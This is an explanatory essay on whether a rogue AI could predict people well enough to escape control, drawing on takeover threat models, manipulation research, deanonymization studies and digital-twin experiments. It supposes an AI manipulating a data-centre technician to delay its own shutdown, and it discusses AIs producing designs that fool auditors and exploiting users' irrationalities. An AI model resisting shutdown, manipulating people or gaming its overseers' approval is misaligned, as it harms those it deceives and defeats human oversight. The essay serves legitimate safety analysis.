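# Could a misaligned AI predict human behaviour well enough to matter?

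## The claim and the argument for it

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines it as a system that pursues unintended objectives. Misalignment can be minor. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an early version of a leading chatbot that threatened one user with blackmail, hacking and ruin, which nobody had intended. A rogue AI is a misaligned AI that acts on its goals against people, outside their control.

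Writers on the subject worry about the scale of the harm a rogue AI might do. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio calls an autonomous system "potentially rogue" if it could behave in ways that would catastrophically harm a large fraction of humanity. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, defines a catastrophe as serious damage to human well-being around the world, with ten million deaths or more. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, reserve the word "existential" for catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or a permanent dystopia. A catastrophic scenario is a course of events in which a rogue AI does harm on Sotala's scale or worse.

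AI systems in late 2026 work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Experts disagree widely about whether such systems or their successors could escape human control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite some who find human extinction plausible and others who think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities. Their report lists "theory of mind" among those abilities and defines it as the ability to infer and predict people's beliefs, motives and reasoning. Some writers go further and claim that detailed knowledge of people would make a rogue AI far more dangerous, because the AI could foresee their responses.

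### The argument in four steps

The claim rests on four steps.

1. The AI has human-specific data: people's writing, choices, records, conversations, habits and institutions.
2. From those data it can predict accurately what people will think, approve of or do.
3. The predictions stay accurate when the AI acts against the people concerned.
4. The accuracy changes what the AI attempts or what it achieves.

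Suppose a rogue AI wants a technician at a data centre to delay shutting it down. From three years of her e-mail, it works out that she gives way to any message that mentions a customer's deadline. The argument holds up to this point, but all of that e-mail comes from ordinary working life, and she may behave differently once something odd is going on and her colleagues have started to warn each other. Her delay also has to affect the outcome. Even a perfect prediction of her behaviour would make no difference if somebody else could cut the power, or if the AI had already copied itself to another building.

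The conclusion requires all four steps, so a critic needs to refute only one. Someone who gives each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gives all four together a chance of about 24%. In practice, each step can be partly true, and it may hold in one scenario but fail in another. For example, showing that no AI could foresee a war cabinet's decisions would not show that no AI could foresee the technician's. Refuting a step would remove one source of danger from AI, but others would remain.

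Bengio, Clare and colleagues name three conditions for losing control of an AI: it has the capabilities to undermine control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the access and opportunity to do harm. Predicting people bears on capability, but the argument's four steps assume the propensity and the opportunity.

### Values, irrationalities and policy

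Gorman and Armstrong (2022) describe the danger most fully in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*. They start from a difficulty in making AI safe: an AI must learn human values in order to serve them, but in doing so it also learns how people behave, which gives it power over them.

Their argument turns on three terms. Preferences are what a person values, and the paper writes them as a reward function, R. Irrationalities are the ineffective ways in which the person goes after those preferences. Formally, they are the departures of the person's decision procedure, the "planner" p, from a perfectly rational one. Policy, written π, is the behaviour that results. Preferences and planner together determine the policy, but nobody can work backwards from the policy alone. A man who watches videos until two in the morning may value videos above sleep, or he may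 value sleep and be bad at stopping. Gorman and Armstrong express this as an inequality,

H(R, p) > H(π),

where H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain one is about a quantity. The pair of preferences and planner contains strictly more information than the policy does, so an observer who knew the whole policy would still be in doubt about what the person wanted. To get from behaviour to values, an AI needs extra "normative assumptions", for instance that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is angry, and that this is a bad thing.

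This gap is a serious obstacle to building an AI that serves people, but it hardly hinders a rogue AI. An AI trying only to steer the late-night viewer doesn't need to know what he really values, because the policy already covers how he would react to each thing the AI might do. And although the policy doesn't reveal a person's preferences, knowing the preferences or the irrationalities reveals much of the policy. A developer who teaches an AI what people value therefore also partly teaches it how to predict them.

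Gorman and Armstrong apply this to an AI whose developers have not finished aligning it, and to what they call a constrained AI. A constrained AI may be one that its makers have confined to certain inputs and outputs, a recommendation system, one agent among many in an economy, or a system of modest intelligence. The more it knows about human policy, the better it can predict reactions, gain influence and remove its constraints. They conclude that such an AI does the least harm if it knows only preferences, more if it knows policy, and the most if it knows only irrationalities. An AI that knows only what people want has to offer them a decent trade to get its own way, whereas one that knows only their irrationalities can get it only by exploiting them.

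They illustrate the point with a simulated video recommender. Each day it picks one of 1,000 videos for a user and scores a point if the user watches to the end. Five numbers between 0 and 1 describe how a video stands on matters of preference, such as genre and storyline, and five more describe its tricks, such as cliff-hangers. Ten matching numbers describe the user. If Δ_R is the distance between video and user on the preference numbers, and Δ_p the distance on the irrationality numbers, the chance that the user watches to the end is

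e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²).

The user's own benefit is 10 − 100Δ_R², where zero is the value of whatever else the user might have done with the time. If a video has Δ_R² = 0.05 and Δ_p² = 0.20, the user finishes it with probability 0.78 and gains 5. If the two distances are swapped, the probability and the recommender's score stay the same, but the user loses 10.

Across 150 simulated users, the recommender given all ten numbers got its video watched about 77% of the time on average. One that started with no information about the user began below 40% and improved as it learned. A third, which always chose the video the user would like best, got its video watched about 46% of the time. Users ended up about 3 points better off per video with this third recommender than if they had done something else, and about 2.4 points worse off with the one given all ten numbers.

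These figures show how much knowledge of a person helps if people are like the simulated ones, each of whom consists of ten fixed numbers and a formula. The simulated users never notice what is happening and never change. The model assumes that the data yield accurate predictions and that the accuracy lasts, and it calculates the resulting benefit. Even so, the recommender with complete information about its user failed on nearly a quarter of days. It had the correct odds for each video but could not always find one with good odds.

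The idea that an AI could gain influence suddenly depends on a further concept, "grounded knowledge". An algorithm has grounded knowledge when it holds symbolic data, such as posts or ratings, and can connect that data to the things in the world it is about. Gorman and Armstrong give the example of someone who searches for advice about a nose still dripping after last night's fight. Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated influenza from search terms, might have counted this as a sign of flu, while an algorithm that understood the sentence would not. An ungrounded algorithm could therefore collect data about people for years and make little of it, then become able to interpret it and use it all at once. This is why Gorman and Armstrong think that even relatively weak AI systems "might suddenly become very influential".

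The simulation gives this only partial support. Its "grounded" recommender began as badly as the one with none of the user's ten true values, overtook those with half of them, and approached the one with all ten. But the program gave it one of these values at random each time the user rejected a video, so it didn't have to work out what anything meant, and it improved quickly but gradually. The abrupt jump is a conjecture, and the source cited for it was a paper still in preparation. The jump may also have partly happened already, since a language model of 2026 would easily interpret the dripping nose, and for ordinary text the step from symbols to meaning has largely been made. The remaining case is an AI that gains access to a large new body of personal data it can already interpret.

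### Social manipulation as a superpower

An earlier version appears in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom listed six abilities that would help an AI take control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, explains that Bostrom counts such an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Social manipulation covers modelling people's psychology as well as persuasion and rhetoric. Bostrom expected an AI to use this ability to persuade its keepers to release it, to recruit human supporters, and to influence what states and organisations do.

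Bostrom argues that the skill follows from general intelligence, because an AI that was good enough at AI research could build itself social skills it lacked. Gorman and Armstrong's argument doesn't require such intelligence, only knowledge in the wrong hands. Sotala, whose position is somewhere between theirs, argues that an AI need not be superhuman at everything to be dangerous, and that one "crucial capability", such as social manipulation, could be enough.

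Later writers have added detail to this idea. Kumar and Garrabrant observe that a good psychological model of people makes manipulating them easier. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that in a strongly hierarchical government or company, an AI would have to influence only the leaders, who would then influence everyone below them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as expecting superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. There is less direct evidence. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties, including persuasion, that could contribute to loss of control, and rated the evidence on persuasion "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier.

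### Four targets of prediction

"Predicting human behaviour" can mean at least four things, and skill at one of them may not carry over to another.

One kind of prediction is about a single person's next response, such as whether the technician will agree to wait an hour after reading the message. Gorman and Armstrong's recommender makes only this kind of prediction.

An AI may also be able to predict the average response of a group. If it sends the same appeal to 100,000 customers, it may correctly forecast that 12% will complain to the company, even if it can't predict which ones. Individual quirks tend to cancel out in a large group, provided that people are not all reacting to the same thing or to each other.

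Whether a regulator orders the shutdown depends on what the law allows and on which of a handful of officials take part in the decision. With so few people involved, individual differences don't average out as they would in a large crowd. But institutions publish their rules and often follow them, which can make their decisions easier to predict.

Last, an AI might try to predict a chain of events: the technician waits, the customers complain, the company hesitates, the regulator delays its order and a minister sides with the company. If the AI had a 90% chance of predicting each event correctly, given that it was right about the earlier ones, it would have a 59% chance of predicting all five. Bostrom's takeover seems to require this kind of foresight because it involves long covert preparation, though an AI that can revise its plan after each event needs less of it.

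### Correlation, base rate and calibration

Researchers score predictions in several ways, and a good score on one can go with a useless forecast on another.

Correlation, written r, measures how closely predictions track real differences, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If four people give $10, $20, $30 and $40 to a charity, and an AI predicted $20, $10, $40 and $30, the correlation is 0.6. The AI separated the two larger givers from the two smaller ones but got the order wrong within each pair. If it had predicted $110, $120, $130 and $140, the correlation would have been 1, even though every forecast was $100 too high.

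A base rate is how often a response occurs in a population before one knows anything about the individual. If 30 employees out of 1,000 would hand over a password to a stranger who asked for it, the base rate is 3%. A forecaster who predicts "will refuse" for everybody is right 97% of the time but finds none of the 30. Now suppose an AI picks out 100 employees, of whom 15 would comply. This forecast is the valuable one to an attacker, even though 85 of the 100 choices are wrong, because the employees it picks are five times as likely to comply as an employee chosen at random.

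Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. An AI that makes 50 predictions with 80% confidence is well calibrated if about 40 come true, and overconfident if only 30 do. Calibration doesn't require much insight. A forecaster who gave each of the 1,000 employees a 3% chance of complying would be well calibrated if about 30 complied, even with no idea which ones would. But an AI acting in secret would badly need good calibration. Some people are harder to persuade than others, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that trying to persuade one of them may leak part of the plan. An AI that overrates its own forecasts would take that risk too often.

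### The main objections

Developers might withhold much of the data about people, leaving an AI with little to predict from. People also give different answers to the same question on different days, which may limit how well anyone can predict them. *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, part of a project by the research group AI Impacts, raises the possibility that the brain is chaotic, in which case differences too small to measure would grow until they made a detailed forecast wrong. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that better foresight brings much advantage over long horizons.

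Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that people and institutions adapt to a system that exploits their past patterns, and adapt faster the harder it exploits them. An attempted AI takeover would also be unprecedented, so data from ordinary life may be a poor guide to how people would behave in one.

Two further objections concern how much prediction would add even if it worked. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, denies that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* describes a route to catastrophe that does not require superhuman manipulation, in which AIs with only human-level ability come to rival civilisation in numbers and resources.

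## The data about people an AI can draw on, and whether it could be withheld

Data about people can reach a language model, the kind of AI behind current chatbots and agents, in several ways. Developers can train the model on the data, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The model can retrieve data while it works, from the web or from a company's files. Someone can put data in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. Some products also have a memory, which carries notes from one conversation into the next. Anyone who wants to withhold data has to consider all of these routes. For example, if a developer removes a forum from the training text, the finished model may still be able to look it up.

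### General text

Developers train language models mainly on ordinary writing such as web pages, books, news and forum threads. Hardly anyone wrote this text to document human behaviour, but it describes what people do in a vast range of situations, so a model that learns to predict the next word also learns many patterns in how people behave.

Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, worked out how much this background is worth. Their measure, the equivalent sample size, is the number of real people whose answers a conventional statistical method needs before it predicts as well as the language model does. They took the 2021 wave of a long-running American household survey and turned each respondent into a short description: a 37-year-old man in Tennessee, say, who works in engineering, has 14 years of education, and is married with one child. They gave the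 description to GPT-4 and asked whether this person owned a home or rented. They did the same for hourly wages, drinking and smoking. Then they trained the conventional methods on more and more respondents until the errors matched. In symbols,

N* = min{N : e_N ≤ e_LLM},

where e_N is the method's expected error after training on N people and e_LLM is the language model's error. GPT-4's training data ended in April 2023 and the survey wave came out in October 2024, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

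| Outcome | GPT-4's error | N* against a random forest | N* against a penalised regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home ownership | 24% wrong | at least 590 | at least 676 |
| Drinking | 40% wrong | at least 41 | at least 59 |
| Hourly wage | $12.50 (root mean square) | at least 17 | at least 20 |
| Smoking | 23% wrong | at least 1 | at least 1 |

The sample sizes are lower bounds at the 95% confidence level. For home ownership, GPT-4 was as informative as a survey of several hundred people. For smoking, there was no evidence that it was more informative than a single respondent.

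GPT-4 was wrong about smoking slightly less often than about homes, but most people don't smoke. If 13% did, someone who asked one random person and assumed everyone else was the same would also be wrong roughly 23% of the time.

The descriptions contained more than a dozen facts about each person, so the predictions relied partly on information in the prompt. The model had learned from general text how those facts relate to the outcome, and it had evidently learned this much better for houses than for wages. Gao and colleagues got broadly similar results from Llama 3, Meta's model of the same period. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may well score higher.

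### Records of behavioural experiments

Psychologists have recorded, trial by trial, what people choose under controlled conditions. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduces Psych-201, a dataset of such records with almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. In one transcript, a participant presses keys to indicate whether "bunkpunk" and "seaplane" are English words. The researchers scored each language model by the probability it gave to the responses people actually gave.

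One study compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the assistants that developers make from them through further training, called post-training. Base models got better at predicting people from one generation to the next, but post-training made them worse in almost every comparison. The average decline was small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations depending on the type of post-training, but it has grown. In the Qwen family it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. One possible reason is that developers reward assistants for correct answers, and people often give incorrect ones.

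A rogue AI that began as an assistant would therefore predict people slightly worse than its base model would. This isn't much protection, because further training can also improve prediction. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, which Binz and others had made in 2025 by training a Llama model further on Psych-101, an earlier and smaller set of experiments. On tasks new to it, Centaur predicted people better than its base model by 0.28 standard deviations. A rogue AI that could run or train such a model could use it as a tool.

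A small model could be enough to predict people's choices, though records of past choices help most with new people in familiar situations. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned fourteen models on Psych-101's 10.7 million choices. With the right settings, a model of 0.6 billion parameters matched the 70-billion-parameter Centaur at predicting new participants in familiar experiments. Before fine-tuning, that small model typically gave a probability of about 48% to the choice a person made, and afterwards about 59%. But on eighteen experiments outside the training set, larger models had a clear advantage, and only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without such training.

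### Population records

Some governments keep registers that record every resident's address, work, income and family over decades. Researchers can rewrite these records as text and train a language model on them. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) does this for 6.9 million people to predict who will move house. *LifeSentence* (2026) applies a similar idea to surveys repeated with the same people over many years. It builds on life2vec, a model of six million Danes, which showed that the sequence of events in a person's life helps predict mortality.

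Registers have nevertheless proved less informative about individuals than their size suggests. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One part used registers covering about 6 million people, and the other used a survey of 1,382. The organisers scored entries by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the people who had a child and seldom picks people who didn't.

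The best register model scored 0.59. It found 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it picked out had one. The best survey model scored 0.76. It found 66% of the people who had a child, and 91% of its picks were correct. Births were more common in the survey sample (22% against 15%), which raises the second score, but the register model also did worse when the organisers tested both on the same people. More advanced methods did not help. A fine-tuned language model and a model in the style of life2vec both scored 0.57, slightly below an ordinary ensemble of decision trees.

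The survey's advantage seems to come largely from asking people what they intended. A simple regression on stated intentions to have children alone scored 0.64, and two strong models did much worse when the researchers removed that information. The register model hardly improved with data on more than 100,000 people. Sivak and colleagues also simulated the role of chance in conception and pregnancy and estimated that the best achievable survey score was between 0.86 and 0.94, so better data could still help.

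A rogue AI might gain less from stealing a whole country's register than from learning the plans of the few people who matter to it. Stealing a register would also be difficult, because the Dutch researchers could use the registers only inside a secure computing environment.

### Material about one person

The technician's three years of e-mail, a medical file, a diary and a browsing history are all more specific than any of this. Such private files rarely enter training text, so an AI would normally get them from a prompt, a memory or a search of the employer's systems. They could reveal habits that no register records, although a few demographic facts are not enough. Binz and colleagues found that adding a participant's age, gender, education and similar details to the prompt made almost no difference to predictions of that participant's responses.

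Recent experiments suggest that general text and personal material overlap, so developers could not simply keep one and discard the other. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave language models a single unsigned text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the reviewer of 55% of some 15,000 confidential reviews for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had been public, so the model must have recognised these researchers from what it had learned about them elsewhere.

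Pseudonyms only partly protected people's identities. The same model named the account behind 31% of recent comments on Reddit, a large discussion site. The figure was 69% for comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the previous year, and 2% for those by people who had not posted there at all. Most of the variation seems to be explained by how much a model had seen of a person. The researchers asked Fable 5.2 to rate its familiarity with each conference reviewer from 0 to 3. It then identified the reviewer for 76% of the reviews by people it had rated 3, and for none of those by people it had rated 0.

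Subject matter explains part of the success at identifying who wrote a paper. Given five keywords about each of 34 new papers, Claude Opus 5.5 named two researchers who worked on the topic, and for 12% of the papers one of the two was an author. This rose to 53% when it had the title and abstract, and to 76% when it had the full text and was asked who had written it.

An AI attacker could also use the models' reported confidence to choose which answers to act on. Fable 5.2 tended to understate its confidence, so it was not well calibrated, but it was right 87% of the time when it reported confidence of 25% or more.

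A model's ability to name authors implies that its weights contain something like a profile of many individuals, including people who are not famous, though naming an author is a different task from predicting what the author will do. Desai and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 could use these profiles to imitate people. It wrote comments in the style of 166 Reddit accounts that it had rated as familiar and had correctly identified from real comments. When the researchers later showed it the imitations, it attributed at least one to the intended account in 45% of cases. Because the model was judging its own imitations, it is not known whether they would have fooled a colleague or friend.

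Web search lets an AI gather data about people who barely appear in its training data. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their professional profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names and links, and gave the result to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly identified 226 users and misidentified 25, for $1 to $4 per person. These users were probably easier to find than most because they had not been hiding. In a harder test, the agent read interviews with 33 scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted, and it appears to have identified nine of the scientists. Once an AI has a person's name, it can search for everything else they have published.

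Language models can also estimate things about a writer that the writer never mentions. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), a model read comments by 300 people, and a second program estimated each person's age from a small sample of the numbers inside the model, without seeing the comments. Its estimates were off by 6.6 years on average, compared with 11.3 years from always guessing the median age. The model had evidently formed an internal estimate of age, or something close to one, as it read.

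However, the 300 authors were synthetic, and real people may fit their demographic group less neatly. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a case in which six leading models misjudged a writer's age and were miscalibrated about it. The researchers chose the case because it ran against the stereotype and they had a record of the writer's true age. They point out that earlier studies mostly used scraped or synthetic text, labelled by the writers themselves or by another model. A model that has learned how seventeen-year-olds usually write will do well on average but fail on an unusual one, which would matter to an AI that had to deal with one particular person.

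### Live feedback

A person talking with an AI gives it new data with every reply. Suppose the AI expects the technician to agree to a delay, but she asks for her manager's number instead. Her reply shows that the forecast was wrong and gives the AI information about her that three years of e-mail may not have contained. The reply becomes part of the prompt for the AI's next message, and a memory feature can save it for the next conversation.

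The closest measurement of how much this helps comes from the psychology transcripts, in which participants often learned the result of each choice before making the next. Oh and Gobet tested what their models relied on by deleting parts of the transcripts. When they kept the sequence of a participant's earlier choices but masked the outcomes and what the participant had seen, the models lost about 76% of what they had gained from training, and their predictions fell below chance. The models were therefore doing more than extending a pattern of key presses. Shuffling the trials also made predictions worse on a task where earlier answers determined which trial came next.

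The researchers masked the stimuli and the outcomes together, so the result doesn't show how much the outcomes alone contributed. A laboratory task is also very different from an argument with a technician. The technician's replies would also let the AI choose a better next message, but that is more a way of influencing her than of predicting what she will do.

### The case for AI without human models

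Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that more people should try to build capable AI without human models. A human model is whatever inside an AI lets it predict what people will think, approve of or do, whether or not it is a separate component. Kumar and Garrabrant were especially concerned about models of approval, because what people approve of can differ from what they would want on reflection.

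Kumar and Garrabrant's leading argument is that an AI's work is harder to check if the AI can model humans. Suppose an AI designs a mass transit system for a new city, and experts inspect the design before it is built. If the AI has no model of humans, it can't aim for the experts' approval, so a design that looks good to them is fairly strong evidence of a good design. An AI that can predict what they will approve of may produce a design with flaws they will miss. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers, which may raise the student's mark but makes it a worse measure of how well they know the subject.

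Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a human model makes an audit less independent, because it increases the mutual information between the AI's output and the human judgement that is supposed to check it. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. Removing the human model doesn't solve the problem completely. If engineers keep rejecting designs and adjusting the AI until one passes, they may end up selecting a design that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, because it operates only when the engineers step in.

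The audit argument assumes far less foresight than a takeover plan requires. The AI only has to predict whether a small group of people will approve, and it may have seen many of their earlier verdicts.

The second danger is manipulation, which is closest to the claim about rogue AI. An AI trying to break into a secure system or hide its activity would find this easier if it could infer which mistakes people make and which loopholes they overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant write that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that only a small change separates an AI with accurate models of people from one that successfully uses those models against them.

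Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a bug could do more harm if an AI's objective represents human values. If a programming mistake led an AI to pursue some objective without limit, they would prefer that objective to be something abstract, such as solving puzzles. If the objective represented human values and the programmers had got a plus or minus sign wrong, the AI would pursue the opposite of what people value. An AI that had an accurate account of people's values and cared about satisfying them would also be a target for threats, because somebody could extract concessions from it by threatening the things people care about.

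### Difficulties and replies

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it isn't obvious how to use an AI that doesn't model people. Even if it were superb at proving theorems or at precise manufacturing, somebody would still have to work out how to use those abilities to bring about a better future. Programmers who try to write down an objective in full usually leave out something they care about, so many approaches have the AI learn from people instead. They also concede that modelling people may be the best way to perform well at many tasks.

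They also concede that tasks reveal information about the people who set them. The specification for a transit system, for example, contains facts about when passengers travel and how long they will wait. Even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever designed it. A developer could therefore delete every psychology textbook from the training data and still teach the AI about people through the tasks it is given.

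Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, thought that avoiding human models would sacrifice too much usefulness. He argued that people want only a few of the many ways an AI could behave. Each bit of information about what they want halves the number of candidates, so 20 bits would reduce a million possible behaviours to about one. The most useful AI systems will be those that acquire and correctly interpret the most bits, and an AI with that much information about what people want is capable of modelling them. A developer that avoids human models will therefore have less useful systems than competitors that don't. Shah thought this could work only if the whole world coordinated very strongly, or if one developer had a large enough lead to accept a less useful system.

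Withholding data about people could also weaken human oversight. In a 2021 conversation, Garrabrant and Shah came to agree that feedback on how an AI reasons, rather than on its results, gives the AI a lot of information about its overseers. Keeping an AI from modelling people would then mean giving up much of that feedback, and an AI whose reasoning nobody had supervised could be dangerous for other reasons. Shah suggested, with numbers he admitted were invented, that such feedback might multiply the information about people in a physics AI by ten, but add only about 1% in an AI for sales or marketing, which has to model people anyway. He concluded that an AI's task matters more than the source of its feedback, and he favoured directing AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales. But he expected this protection to fail for an AI far above human ability, because if it sought resources,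 it would benefit from learning about people and might do so very quickly.

A commenter on the 2019 essay raised another objection, that the reasoning behind the phrase "close in design space" would also count against useful programs. The commenter imagined a data scientist at a police department who wants to predict which crimes detectives will solve, so that they don't waste time on the others. The program would contain information about how crimes go unsolved, and the commenter asked whether the department should drop it for being too close to a program that plans the perfect crime.

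This is a fair criticism of the phrase. The police program can't plan, and knowledge of unsolved crimes doesn't give it the ability or a motive. An AI agent that already plans and acts is different, because knowledge of people might be the main thing it lacks. By 2021 Garrabrant had also changed his argument for the closeness, basing it on what an overseer could detect. Somebody inspecting an AI's internal workings might learn to tell reasoning about physics from reasoning about people, and could then forbid all reasoning about people. Telling honest modelling of people from modelling meant to manipulate them would be much harder. The police example doesn't count against this argument, but the argument depends on inspection tools that Garrabrant thought might take twenty years of serious effort, even for the easier distinction.

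### What happens when developers filter the training data

Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Developers later trained their most capable systems on human text. The closest equivalent to Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal for such a system is to filter the training data.

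Filtering training data takes little computation, at least for a narrow subject. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter for knowledge related to biological weapons. A list of suspicious terms flags documents, and a small classifier then selects which of them to remove, using less than 1% of the computation that went into training the model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes single tokens, which are words or pieces of words, instead of whole documents. In tests on medical knowledge, it finds that removing tokens reduces general ability less for the same effect, works better as models get larger, and remains effective when somebody fine-tunes the model to restore the missing knowledge.

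How well withholding data resists later fine-tuning is a matter of degree. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) measures how long a model takes to relearn biology after researchers have kept it out of a training set made from Wikipedia. With a strict filter, relearning took 350 steps of fine-tuning, each with 260,000 tokens of biology, or about 91 million tokens in total. With a weaker filter, it took 325 steps. It also took 350 steps with an alternative method, which confines the biology to certain parts of the model and then deletes those parts.

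*DETER* (2026) removed medical documents from the training data and then used some of them as negative examples, repeatedly adjusting the model during training to make it worse at predicting them. This made medicine substantially harder to relearn than filtering alone did, with only a limited loss of other abilities.

Withholding data from a model may have no lasting effect if the model is later trained on that data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), a model that predicts the properties of proteins was trained without viral proteins. It ranked the effects of viral mutations less accurately than an unfiltered model, with a correlation 0.116 lower. Fine-tuning both models on a mixture of viral and non-viral measurements reduced the gap to 0.063. Training the filtered model on the withheld data instead left no measurable gap.

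Removed knowledge thus seems to stay removed until somebody supplies it again, and the best methods make it harder to restore. Removal may be enough for biological weapons, where the crucial documents are few and an attacker may struggle to obtain them. But text about people is everywhere, so an AI with web access could easily find more of it, and it could read a person's messages in its prompt without any retraining.

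None of these experiments tried to remove knowledge of human behaviour, and it is hard to see how a filter could identify it. Medicine has its own vocabulary, but human behaviour turns up in novels, court judgments, customer complaints, recipe comments and the notes programmers leave for each other. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" even for medicine, because the classifier picks out text related to a subject, not specifically the text that builds a dangerous skill. Removing all text related to people would leave very little training data.

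Developers could withhold narrower categories more easily. They could leave out transcripts of psychology experiments, population registers and the posts of private individuals, and they could restrict an AI's memory and its access to staff e-mail. The AI would then lack some of the most specific data but keep a general understanding of people. Developers would have to exclude posts before training because, as Desai and colleagues note, deleting old writing doesn't remove it from the weights of existing models. Disguising new writing helps only somewhat. When another AI reworded Reddit comments to hide their authors' style, the share that Opus 5.5 identified fell from 17% to 10%.

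## Predicting what one person will do

An AI that had three years of the technician's e-mail would still have to predict how she would respond to one particular message. Researchers have mostly studied this kind of prediction with digital twins, which are language models given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. Companies sell twins as a cheap substitute for customers in market research, so most of the evidence is about survey answers.

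### How researchers build and score a twin

Researchers usually begin by asking someone several hundred questions or recording a long interview. They put the answers or the transcript into a language model's prompt, then add another question that the person has answered, leaving out the answer. They tell the model to reply as the person would and compare its reply with the real answer. They usually don't retrain the model, so the same model can simulate a thousand people, using a different prompt for each.

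The score means little without a comparison, so researchers put the same questions to a model that has no personal data, or only a few demographic facts. If a twin gets 70% of answers right and a model with no personal data gets 68%, the personal data has added only two points.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used two main measures. They calculate accuracy for one answer as

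1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale.

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one out of a possible six, which gives an accuracy of 0.83. This measure favours guesses near the middle of the scale, because a twin that answers 4 to every question never scores below 0.5.

Their other measure is the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers to the same question. Suppose two employees of the same age and background rate their sense of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins that know only their demographics answer 3 for both, while twins with full profiles answer 3 and 5. All four answers are off by one, so accuracy is the same, but only the full-profile answers show which employee feels less in control. Similarly, on one of the real questions, full profiles raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy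 only from 0.892 to 0.907.

An attacker choosing which of two employees to approach would care about the correlation, while one who had to deal with a particular employee would care more about accuracy.

### The Columbia mega-study

Peng and colleagues, most of them at Columbia University, ran 19 studies after registering their methods and outcomes. They recruited participants from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset about 2,058 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions. Over half the questions came from personality tests, and the rest covered demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences, reasoning biases and prices. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 of these people took part in the new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job. GPT-4.1 then acted as each participant's twin and answered the new studies' questions.

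| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference in accuracy between full profiles and demographics alone is small enough to be due to chance. On a seven-point scale, predictions from full profiles would be off by about 1.5 points on average, and predictions without personal data by about 1.6. The correlation for predictions without personal data is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers varied with the wording.

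Full profiles improved the correlation more, and it was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. But the average was only 0.2, so the twins' answers account for roughly 4% of the differences between people.

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in the twins' answers. One is "insufficient individuation", meaning the twins are too much alike. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 outcomes. A twin's answer was on average 0.25 of the scale away from its own human's answer, but only 0.18 away from the answer of the model with no personal data. The twins also stereotyped. Their answers were even closer, at 0.13, to those of a model that had only the demographic facts, so most of the 500 answers had little effect.

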